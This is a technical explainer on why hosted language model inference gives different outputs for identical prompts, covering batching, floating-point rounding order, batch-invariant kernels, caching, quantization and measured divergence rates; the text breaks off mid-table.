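# Determinism and reproducibility of neural network inference as a formal requirement

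## What does a language model server compute, and where could two runs differ?

Neural network inference means using a trained network to turn an input into an output. The weights, which are the numbers that training set, stay fixed. A computation is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Loosely speaking, it is reproducible if someone who repeats it gets the same result. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, are often neither deterministic nor reproducible when a company runs them on a server. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues report in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* that users of hosted models commonly see different outputs for the same input, even under settings that should completely fix the output.

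Differences between runs hardly matter for a lot of everyday use, and in creative writing people may want the variety. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) name evaluation, auditing and automated software tests as jobs that need determinism. If an honest provider's answer could change between runs, an auditor who re-runs the model to check that answer can't treat a mismatch as proof of dishonesty. Following one request through a server helps show where such changes could arise.

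### From text to logits

When a server receives a request such as "The sky looks", a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers with the same structure. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, a feed-forward network applies two large matrix multiplications to each vector, and normalization steps rescale the numbers. One pass through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

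The network condenses the context into a single vector with between a thousand and ten thousand coordinates. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. For each token, the server multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products to get the token's logit, which is its score as a candidate for the next position. Each logit is therefore a sum of many numbers, as are most of the intermediate values used to compute it.

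Logits can be any real numbers. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v,

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so only the gaps between logits count. If the vocabulary held just three candidates, "blue", "clear" and "grey", with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, their probabilities would be about 55%, 33% and 12%.

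The server picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get logits for the next position. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Each chosen token is part of the input to every later step, so one changed token can change everything that follows.

For two runs to have "the same input", they must have the same length limit as well as the same prompt. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on one set of school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, because every answer broke off before it was complete, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

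### Choosing the token

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit, "blue" in the example. It involves no random draw, but Aboulalaâ notes that it tends to produce flat text and fall into repetitive loops, which is one reason conversational systems usually sample instead.

Sampling means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one for each token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. "Blue" has 55% of the line, so the dart lands elsewhere 45% of the time. A setting called the temperature, T, changes the segment lengths before the throw by dividing every logit by T. High temperatures make the lengths more equal, and low temperatures lengthen the most likely token's segment. As T approaches zero, that segment fills the whole line, which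 is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero".

Software does not throw darts, of course. It runs a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking whether providers run the model they advertise, describe how most modern serving software uses these numbers. The method is the Gumbel-max trick, and it works like this:

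1. From the seed, generate a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Convert each U into a noise value g = −log(−log U). Values made this way follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives the trick its name.
3. Take the token with the largest value of z(v) + T·g(v).

Suppose T is 1 and the seed gives U = 0.3 for "blue", 0.8 for "clear" and 0.5 for "grey". The noise values are then −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the totals are 1.81, 3.00 and 0.87. The server outputs "clear", but with another seed it might have output "blue".

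The Gumbel-max trick selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. To check this for T = 1, let S be the sum of exp(z(u)) over the vocabulary, and call each token's logit plus its Gumbel noise its total. Token v is chosen with total x when its total equals x and every other token's total is below x. Multiplying the density for v by the probability for the other tokens gives exp(z(v))·exp(−x)·exp(−S·exp(−x)), which integrates over all x to exp(z(v))/S. The dart method gives the same probabilities but needs running sums across the vocabulary. The Gumbel-max trick suits parallel hardware better because it handles each token separately and then takes one maximum.

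Sampling is then a fixed function of two inputs, the logits and the seed. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, treats a model's sampling as a deterministic mapping from noise to text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the model's input, and replays the noise to see what the text would have been. Greedy decoding is the case T = 0, in which the noise has no effect and the seed is unused.

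If several requests share one random number generator, the noise that a request receives can depend on how many numbers the server drew for the others first. The serving system in *CoRun* (2026) avoids this by tying the generator's state to the request, so that a seed produces the same noise regardless of who else is using the server. But a seed fixes only the noise, and if the logits change, the same noise can pick a different token. In *Reproducibility*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, the developers explain that the seed defaults to 0 but that vLLM does not guarantee reproducible results by default, for the sake of speed.

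### Prefill, decode and other people's requests

A language model server processes the prompt in a phase called prefill, then generates the output in a phase called decode. All the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the server can process them in parallel during prefill. Each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token, and the server stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. Each decode step runs a forward pass on one new token, adds its keys and values to the cache, and reads the whole cache to compute the next token. Prefill and decode perform the same mathematical operations, but prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second, according to Karvonen and colleagues, because parallel work keeps the hardware busier.

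That hardware is usually a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that carries out many small calculations at once. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Kernels are fast because they divide an operation into pieces, compute the pieces simultaneously and combine the results. For the largest models, engineers also split each layer's weight matrices across several GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism. The serving software, or engine, controls which inputs the kernels process and when.

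Decoding for a single user uses such a machine very inefficiently. Every step reads the entire model from memory to produce one token, which is the starting point of *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator for planning inference servers. A server that processes many requests together, as a batch, reads the weights once per step for all of them. With an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, Verma measured about 140 tokens per second for one request at a time and about 17,700 when the engine set the batch size automatically. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for the GPU, this cut the cost of a million output tokens from $7.96 to about six cents, so commercial providers are unlikely to give up batching readily.

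Under continuous batching, which *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes as the norm in modern systems, a finished request leaves the batch at the end of a step and a waiting one can join at the next. *LLM-Emu* (2026), an emulator for serving software, notes that the shape of the batch changes at every iteration. The engine may also split a long prompt into chunks so that prefill doesn't delay other requests' decoding, reuse the cached keys and values of an earlier request that began with the same words, or discard part of a cache when memory runs short and recompute it later. Many different executions can therefore produce the same answer. *Vosti* (2026), a project to specify and verify deterministic inference, sets the standard that these choices "should change performance, not model results."

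### How many digits the numbers keep

A computer stores a real number in a limited number of bits. In the floating-point formats that neural networks use, the exponent bits set the number's scale, and the number of fraction bits determines how closely spaced the representable values are at that scale. Three formats matter for inference.

| Format | Total bits | Fraction bits | Decimal digits kept | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
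|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | about 7.2 | 1.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | about 3.3 | 1.000977 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | about 2.4 | 1.007812 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give 1.00012 as an example. FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while both 16-bit formats round it to 1.

The 16-bit formats take half the memory of FP32, which matters because memory traffic limits decoding speed. BF16 has a wider range than FP16 but less precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) explains that BF16 became the standard for training large models because it can hold numbers that would overflow FP16, so engineers need to do much less rescaling. The gaps between BF16 values widen as numbers grow. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart, so logits of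 24.51 and 24.55 would both round to 24.5 and the two tokens would tie. Every operation that stores its result in a 16-bit format rounds it, and because of rounding, the order in which a kernel adds up a list can affect the total.

### Four things people call reproducibility

Someone who asks whether a model server is reproducible may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

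One question is whether the same machine produces bit-identical logits when a request is repeated with the deployment configuration fixed, meaning the same weights, number formats, software, kernels and hardware. The logits can still vary in two ways, and a server can have one kind of variation without the other. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variation that occurs when the server repeats exactly the same steps on the same shapes from variation that appears when something like the size or padding of the batch changes.

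Getting the same bits on another machine is a separate and harder goal. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that greedy outputs can diverge between GPU models even with identical weights, prompts and software versions. vLLM's settings for reproducible results apply only on the same hardware and with the same version of vLLM.

Most users never see logits and care only whether the text is the same. With the same choice rule and the same noise, identical logits guarantee identical text. But two runs can also produce identical text when their arithmetic differs throughout. For example, if the logit of "blue" changes from 2.0 to 1.99, greedy decoding still outputs "blue". Verma's term "bitwise replay" can mislead, because it requires identical tokens or output bytes, not identical logits.

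Scientists also ask whether a repeated study reaches the same conclusion. Verma defines two kinds of reproducibility for this question. Task-level reproducibility requires correctness, or some other declared outcome, to stay within a set tolerance when the execution changes. Statistical reproducibility requires averages over repeated runs to agree within a declared interval. Neither requires identical text. When Verma switched the reuse of cached prompt beginnings on and off, the wording changed on 34 to 47% of mathematics problems, but average accuracy barely moved. Identical text doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion either, because a perfectly deterministic server with the 8-token limit would return the same misleading 0.08% every time.

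### The puzzle

On this account, nothing in the server is random. The weights are fixed, greedy decoding does not sample, and sampling with a fixed seed uses the same random numbers in every run.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tests the popular explanation that runs differ because a GPU's parallel units finish in varying order, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Its test code multiplies the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times, and every result is bitwise identical to the first. The article also states that all the kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic, and that the forward pass of a whole inference server can reasonably be called deterministic too.

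The other suspect is the company a request keeps. A user who sends the same prompt twice may well share a batch with different strangers each time, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) points out. But on paper the strangers shouldn't matter. Gond and colleagues stress that the computation for one token takes nothing from the values of other requests' tokens. (Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, are an exception, because tokens from different requests can compete for limited places.)

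*BlockLock* reports a test on 188 queries that ask a model to call a software function. Changing the shape of the batch was enough to change the function call for two of them.

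## Why do identical prompts give different answers at temperature zero?

The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a kernel adds up a list of numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a different total. The differences are usually tiny, but occasionally one gives a different token the highest logit, and greedy decoding then continues from that token.

### Addition with rounding

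In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). This property, associativity, fails for floating-point numbers because the computer rounds after every step. Adding 1, 1, 2²⁴ and 1 in different orders in FP32 is enough to show this. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, FP32 can hold only even numbers. An odd total lies exactly halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it to the one whose last fraction bit is zero, which in this range is the multiple of four.

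| Step | Adding from left to right | Adding each half first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 + 16,777,216 = 16,777,218 | 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216 |
| 3 | 16,777,218 + 1 rounds to 16,777,220 | 2 + 16,777,216 = 16,777,218 |

The exact total is 16,777,219. Every step in both columns follows the rounding rule, yet one total is 1 too high and the other is 1 too low.

In BF16 the same thing happens with much more ordinary numbers. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 value, so adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is too small to change the total. In FP32 both orders give the same bits.

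Matrix multiplication kernels usually limit rounding error by keeping the running total in FP32 and rounding to 16 bits only at the end. Two orders of addition then often give the same BF16 number. But if the two FP32 totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, a difference in the last FP32 bit becomes a full BF16 step, which is about 0.8% near 1. A forward pass computes so many of these sums that some will fall near a boundary.

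### Tiles and split sums

Most of the computation in a forward pass is multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N weight matrix. The model's design fixes K and N. Each row of the first matrix belongs to one token, so M is the number of tokens the server is processing in that step. During decode, each request usually contributes one token, so M is usually the number of requests in the batch. Every entry of the result is a sum of K products, and K is often in the thousands.

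A large GPU has more than a hundred processors, called streaming multiprocessors. To spread the work over them, a kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads called a thread block. The block goes through the K products in slices and adds each slice to a running total. NVIDIA's guide *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* explains that large tiles need fewer reads from memory but can extend past the edge of a small matrix, which leaves some threads without useful work.

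Small batches can also leave most of a GPU's multiprocessors idle. With tiles of 128 by 128 and N = 4,096, a step with 2,048 tokens gives 512 tiles, enough to fill the GPU, but a decode step with 8 requests gives only 32. Split-K addresses this by dividing each tile's sum among several thread blocks. Each block adds up part of the K products, and a further step adds the partial totals. NVIDIA's programming example *Split-K* recommends this for matrices with small M and N but large K.

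In the company's guide, 16 partitions turn a sum of 4,096 products into 16 sums of 256. With 20 partitions, the kernel computes 19 sums of 204 products and one of 220. The number of partitions would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result in floating-point arithmetic because each choice gives a different reduction order, as in the two columns of the table above, where "each half first" is split-K with two partitions.

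According to Gond and colleagues, the shapes of the matrices determine whether a kernel uses split-K and how many pieces it makes. M changes as requests come and go, so a token's products may be grouped differently even when the token and the weights are the same.

Attention has a similar problem, because each new token combines information from a long list of cached keys and values, and kernels often split that list among thread blocks. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of kernels written by AI agents, includes code in which the batch size sets the number of splits. For requests with long caches, the code targets 528 blocks of work and counts eight per request before splitting, so a batch of 8 requests gets 9 splits and a batch of 16 gets 5. Of the 83 released kernels for which the question made sense, 19 gave results that depended on the batch.

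### Does it matter which thread finishes first?

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication a thousand times and got identical bits every time. Yuan and colleagues accept the popular explanation that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum, but if that were the main cause of differing answers, the bits should have differed at least occasionally.

The order in which threads finish matters only if a kernel adds partial results as they arrive. Some kernels do this with an instruction called an atomic add, which lets many threads safely update one total but doesn't control the order of the updates. A kernel can instead combine results in a fixed tree. Each thread combines its own numbers, small groups of threads combine their results, whole blocks combine theirs, and a second kernel adds up the block totals. A slow block then delays the answer but doesn't change the order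 of addition.

NVIDIA's library of basic GPU operations can sum a list with either atomic adds or a tree. Atomic adds are faster, especially for short lists, because a single kernel can compute the whole sum, but repeated calls return slightly different totals. The tree is the default, and on one GPU it returns the same bits every time. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, has a similar guarantee. A developer forum thread, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes documentation stating that a given version of the software returns identical bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of multiprocessors.

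Language models mostly use kernels of the second kind. Thinking Machines Lab states that a typical forward pass usually contains no atomic adds, and Bao and colleagues also describe them as uncommon. One exception involves LoRA, a method supported by many servers that customizes a model by adding small matrices to its layers. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* says that in batch-invariant mode, which users can turn on, the software sums one of the LoRA products in eight fixed pieces "instead of with atomics". So thread timing may well affect the output of a LoRA-customized model running with default settings.

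An experiment on whole models supports the same conclusion as the matrix test. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 tool-using tasks twice on each of ten configurations, sending one request at a time and recomputing every prompt from scratch. The second run matched the first in all 277,280 tokens and in every probability that the software reported, even though the threads were as free to finish in a different order as they are on a busy server. Yuan and colleagues' experiments don't support the thread-timing explanation either, because they varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, each of which changes the planned order of addition.

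The repeated multiplication keeps the shape fixed. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, reproduces another test by Thinking Machines Lab that changes it. The code multiplies a single row by a matrix, then multiplies a full batch containing that row by the same matrix. The two results for the row differ by as much as 1,669.25, a gap that is so large because the test matrices contain large numbers. Thread timing need not be the cause, since each multiplication can give the same bits every time and the two results can still differ.

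### The load is a hidden input

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one token doesn't depend on the size or contents of the batch around it. Gond and colleagues list the standard cuBLAS matrix multiplication and the usual normalization kernels as not batch-invariant. These kernels are position-invariant, so a token's result doesn't depend on its place in a batch of fixed size. Such a kernel uses the same reduction order for every row and changes it only when the shape changes.

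With this distinction, four statements by Thinking Machines Lab that sound contradictory turn out to be compatible:

1. Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic.
2. The kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic.
3. The forward pass of a whole inference server is deterministic too.
4. Anyone who uses the server gets nondeterministic results.

The first statement is about kernels with atomic adds, which the forward pass mostly avoids. The third and fourth define the input differently. Suppose a server processes requests x₁, …, xₙ together. The logits for the first request are then a fixed function F(x₁; x₂, …, xₙ), so submitting the same batch again would return the same bits. But a user controls only x₁ and can neither see nor repeat the other requests, which depend on who else is using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab therefore attributes the randomness to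 the server's load rather than to the arithmetic.

In the simplest case, F depends on the other requests only through their number, though sometimes their lengths matter too. One user's text does not leak into another user's answer. One model tested in *Vosti* has some layers in which each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. For such layers, FlashAttention 3, a widely used attention kernel, uses a length limit for the whole batch to decide whether it must mask anything outside the window, and that decision also affects its tiling. A long request can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one in the same batch. Gond and colleagues list the same kernel as batch-invariant when it does not split the cache, so a kernel can be batch-invariant for one model but not for another.

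If load is the hidden input, fixing the schedule should restore reproducibility without changing the kernels. vLLM's options are consistent with this. Users who run a fixed list of prompts offline can make the scheduling deterministic, which is enough for reproducibility on the same hardware and software version. For an online server, where requests arrive whenever people send them, the only option is batch-invariant kernels, which make the result insensitive to the schedule. Thinking Machines Lab expects the same variation on servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs instead of GPUs, because they also group requests according to load.

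### From the last bit to a different answer

A rounding difference in an early layer affects everything that later layers compute from it. By the end of the forward pass, most logits may differ slightly from the values they would have had in a different batch. The difference also enters the KV cache, so it affects the computation for later tokens even while the generated text is still the same.

Nearly all rounding differences leave the token chosen by greedy decoding unchanged. If rounding moves each logit by at most e, the top token can change only when the gap between the top two logits is no larger than 2e. When one continuation is clearly the best, the gap is far larger than that, and both runs choose the same token. The runs can choose different tokens when the top two logits are nearly tied, which happens when two words would fit about equally well.

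Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs of the same question parted.

| Candidate | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". A single rounding step could explain the change of about three percentage points in their probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which in the first run was ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125. This is also the distance between neighbouring BF16 values from 16 to 32. If the two logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next value would have been enough to close the gap. In the second run the gap is practically zero, and the probabilities of the two words differ by a hundredth of a percentage point.

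Sampling with a fixed seed can flip between tokens in the same way when the two highest totals of logit plus noise are nearly equal, so raising the temperature doesn't remove the problem.

Longer answers have more chances for a near-tie. If one token in a thousand were close enough to flip, and the flips were independent, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such token. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two candidates are often extremely close in probability in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

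After the first differing token, the two runs have different inputs, and a sentence that continues with "know" needs different words from one that continues with "have". Gond and colleagues compared answers generated one request at a time with answers to the same requests in changing batches. The answers commonly matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most pairs differed again almost immediately. The comparison was position by position, so two answers that made the same point in different words would still count as different.

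The consequences can be greater when the model acts as an agent. The changed token may be part of a command to another program, as *Same Request, Different Answer* points out, and that program's reply becomes part of the next prompt. The two runs have then received different information from the outside world, so even perfect arithmetic from there on wouldn't make them match again.

### Other causes

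Chunk size, like batch size, can change between two identical requests. When a server splits a long prompt into chunks, their size may depend on the current load, and different chunk sizes give the kernels inputs of different shapes. *Vosti* traces one mismatch to an attention kernel in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Attention kernels process earlier tokens in tiles and subtract the largest score seen so far to keep the exponentials from overflowing. With some chunk sizes, the vLLM kernel also processes tiles in which every token is hidden from the current one. Such a tile should contribute nothing, but it can change the starting maximum from minus infinity to zero, which changes how later values round.

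The state of a server's prefix cache can also change the answer. When a server reuses a cached prefix, a forward pass handles fewer tokens than it would from a cold start. *Same Request, Different Answer* attributes the resulting differences to changed shapes and a changed order of addition. Its experiments did not trace the individual kernels, but they did show that the cached state was responsible. In a control with 40 questions, the researchers restored the cache's state before each repeat. The cached and recomputed routes each reproduced their own results on all 40, but the two sets of results still differed. llama.cpp, one of the programs tested, also keeps a second store of whole past conversations and selects from it by similarity, so its answer can depend on what the server processed much earlier.

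A server may also compute the same token's values in prefill one time and in decode another, for example when it rebuilds a discarded part of a cache. In the serving program SGLang, one set of attention kernels uses different numerical methods for the two phases, and *Vosti* found that fixing the number of splits did not make the two phases' results match.

Mixture-of-experts models can give different answers for a reason unrelated to rounding. When a sub-network, or expert, can take only a limited number of tokens, a token may lose its place to one from another request and go to a different expert or skip the expert. Karvonen and colleagues list this among the sources of nondeterminism. The output then depends on the contents of other people's requests, and exact arithmetic would not help because the server is applying different weights to the token. Models without such capacity limits avoid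 this competition, though rounding can still change which experts a token goes to when their scores are nearly tied.

With tensor parallelism, the order of addition depends on the number of GPUs. If two GPUs each hold half of a weight matrix, each may compute half of a sum, and an operation called all-reduce adds the halves and gives both GPUs the total. In the four-number example, one GPU working from left to right gets 16,777,220, while two GPUs get 16,777,218. The order also depends on how all-reduce combines the partial totals. In a ring-based all-reduce, the GPUs pass them around a circle, and different parts of the data start at different points, so an entry's position in the data affects its order of addition. Gond and colleagues therefore list this method as neither batch-invariant nor position-invariant. For data of certain sizes, vLLM can switch between two all-reduce programs as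 the batch grows.

GPU models differ in their number of multiprocessors and in their instructions for multiplying matrices. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) gives the example of a matrix instruction specific to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. NVIDIA warns that functions in one of its libraries may not give bit-identical results for the same inputs if the architecture or the number of threads changes.

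| Cause | What changes in the computation | Can it vary within one deployment configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chunking | Number of prompt tokens in each forward pass | Yes, with the load |
| Cached or recomputed prefix | How much of the prompt the server computes afresh | Yes, with earlier requests |
| Prefill or decode | Which attention kernel handles a token | Yes, for example after the server discards part of a cache |
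| Expert routing with capacity limits | Which sub-networks process a token | Yes, with the contents of other requests |
| Number of GPUs | How the GPUs divide each sum and combine the parts | No |
| GPU type | Tile sizes, instructions and number of multiprocessors | No |

The factors in the last two rows are fixed for any one machine, but a provider with several types of hardware may run the same prompt on different types on different days. Its users would then see variation even if each machine were deterministic.

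A provider can, without notice, replace the weights behind an unchanged model name, store them in fewer bits, or install a new version of a kernel library. Any of these changes the deployment configuration, so if answers differ before and after the change, that is not evidence against run-to-run determinism. The cuBLAS guarantee likewise does not extend across software versions. Faults in the serving software can also be introduced unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept Anthropic's inference service from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. It went undetected for weeks.

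## How often do the outputs differ, and by how much?

Published rates of differing outputs range from a few percent of answers to nearly all of them. Much of this variation depends on what the researchers changed between runs and whether they counted changes in wording or changes in results.

### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

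Without those kernels, the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, according to The Signal, a newsletter that retold the experiment, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This split explains little of the variety, because the 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct answers. At least 72 came from the other 992 runs, which diverged later.

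*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* proposes expressing such leftover variation as a temperature, namely the one a model appears to run at when its nominal temperature is zero but the serving environment disturbs its computation. When a server samples from two candidate tokens at temperature T, the odds in favor of the one with the higher logit are exp(d/T) to 1, where d is the gap between their logits. The odds at the Feynman fork were 992 to 8, or 124 to 1. If the two logits were 0.1 apart, sampling at a temperature of about 0.02 would give the same odds. The analogy isn't exact, because rounding can change the choice only when the top logits are nearly tied, whereas sampling at even a low temperature gives every token some chance.

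Measuring how often outputs differ in ordinary traffic takes more than one prompt. Gond and colleagues compared batched and unbatched answers to 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The batched requests arrived at six per second, and every answer was 512 tokens long. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before diverging, and some pairs matched throughout.

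Comparing whole answers exaggerates how often the arithmetic changes the choice of token, because one changed token can make hundreds of later ones differ. Gond and colleagues' serving system avoids this by checking tokens against a rerun with fixed shapes and, after a mismatch, resuming from the last token that agreed. More than half of its requests finish without a mismatch. For 512-token answers, a 50% chance of finishing without a mismatch would correspond to about one changed token in every 740.

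### Commercial services

In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues report 4,104 controlled experiments on eight models and five providers of APIs, the interfaces through which programs use hosted models. Every experiment used greedy decoding and fixed seeds. Models used through an API reproduced their own output exactly 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally. In tests with several conversational turns or retrieved documents, one model never gave the same output twice in 50 runs.

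Based on a further experiment, Rover and colleagues attributed the differences to the complexity of production infrastructure rather than to the cloud itself. That explanation fits what is known about batching, but a customer can't tell a change in batch size from a switch to another type of GPU or an unannounced model update, so the 22.1% can't be attributed to any one of them.

Most of the variation was in wording, which is why users tend not to notice it. The answers scored above 0.97 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and has a maximum of 1. A high score doesn't guarantee that the facts agree, because phrases such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are similar but don't name the same place.

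Some hosted models' final answers vary much less between runs than the reasoning that precedes them. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test in which models write code that builds three-dimensional objects, ran three of Google's Gemini 3 models with three seeds each. At temperature zero, the outputs were nearly bit-identical across seeds, but the reasoning the models wrote beforehand was not.

Outsiders can't run a temperature-zero test on many commercial models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, of which 33 offer no control over temperature. These 33 include 27 from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and five Anthropic releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Some reject the setting, and others accept it but ignore it. Another 25 models don't accept a seed. When one of these models gives two different answers, deliberate sampling may be the only cause.

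### Agents and compressed weights

People who run models on their own hardware often quantize them, storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory. *Same Request, Different Answer* measured how quantization interacts with prefix caching on 80 tool-using tasks. Each task was an episode of about ten requests, and an episode counted as changed if any token differed between the runs with and without caching. None of the 800 repeats without caching changed, so the cache accounts for the differences.

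The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the serving program llama.cpp. The researchers followed their original runs with a controlled experiment that put the episodes in ten random orders to vary the cache's history. The last column comes from a separate test with single mathematics questions.

| Weights | Episodes changed, original runs | Episodes changed, mean of ten orders | Single answers changed |
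|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 45.4% |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 48.0% |

At 16 bits, caching rarely changed the answer to a single request but changed more than a third of episodes. Chaining requests could account for most of that difference. If each of ten requests had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, 30% of episodes would change. The same calculation at four bits would give more than 99%, well above the 82.5% observed, so requests in the two workloads can't be equally likely to change. In the episodes that changed, the first difference typically came within the first few requests, so it could affect several later ones.

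Quantization could cause more flips by creating more near-ties or by making the disturbance from caching larger. The researchers recorded the gap between the top two logits at every position. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common at three bits as at 16, but caching shifted the gap 4.9 times as much. They also converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, so that the same rounded values ran through the 16-bit kernels. The share of changed episodes fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, about the same as for the original 16-bit model. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from the kernels that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, and other serving programs may not show it. Caching alone can still have a large effect on vLLM, where two 16-bit models changed on 62.5% and 53.8% of episodes.

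The experiment couldn't show whether the agents became better or worse at their tasks, because the models solved too few episodes to compare (between 1.2% and 18.8%, depending on the configuration).

### How answers can change while the average stays put

The mathematics questions are more informative because the models got about nine in ten right. In the largest run, with 500 questions and four-bit weights, caching changed the text of 227 answers. Only 12 of those changes affected whether the answer was correct. Nine answers went from wrong to right with caching on and three went from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.8%.

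Differently worded solutions usually reach the same number, so a change in wording seldom affects the score. The few changes that do affect it go in both directions and partly cancel. Across five configurations and 1,300 comparisons, correctness changed 20 times, 13 in favour of caching and 7 against. A fair coin tossed 20 times splits at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time, so this is no evidence that caching improves accuracy.

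Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. If a fraction f of n questions changes correctness between two runs, independently and with equal chances in each direction, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of √(f/n). With f at 1.5%, as in these tests, that is about 0.3 percentage points for 1,300 questions and 2.2 points for 30. If a fifth of the answers changed correctness, it would be 2 points for 500 questions and 8 points for 30. The average is therefore steady when the test is long and few results change, but this doesn't help someone who needs a particular answer to be repeatable.

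Changes in correctness are easy to miscount. The scoring program in *Same Request, Different Answer* at first accepted only the answer format specified in the prompt, and it marked between 13% and 37% of responses wrong for their formatting alone. This inflated the count of apparent changes roughly fourfold, until the researchers rescored the stored responses.

### When the average moves

Yuan and colleagues tested conditions in which differences cancel poorly. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. One of their benchmarks, AIME'24, has only 30 competition mathematics problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, and the typical standard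 deviation of answer length on a single problem. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
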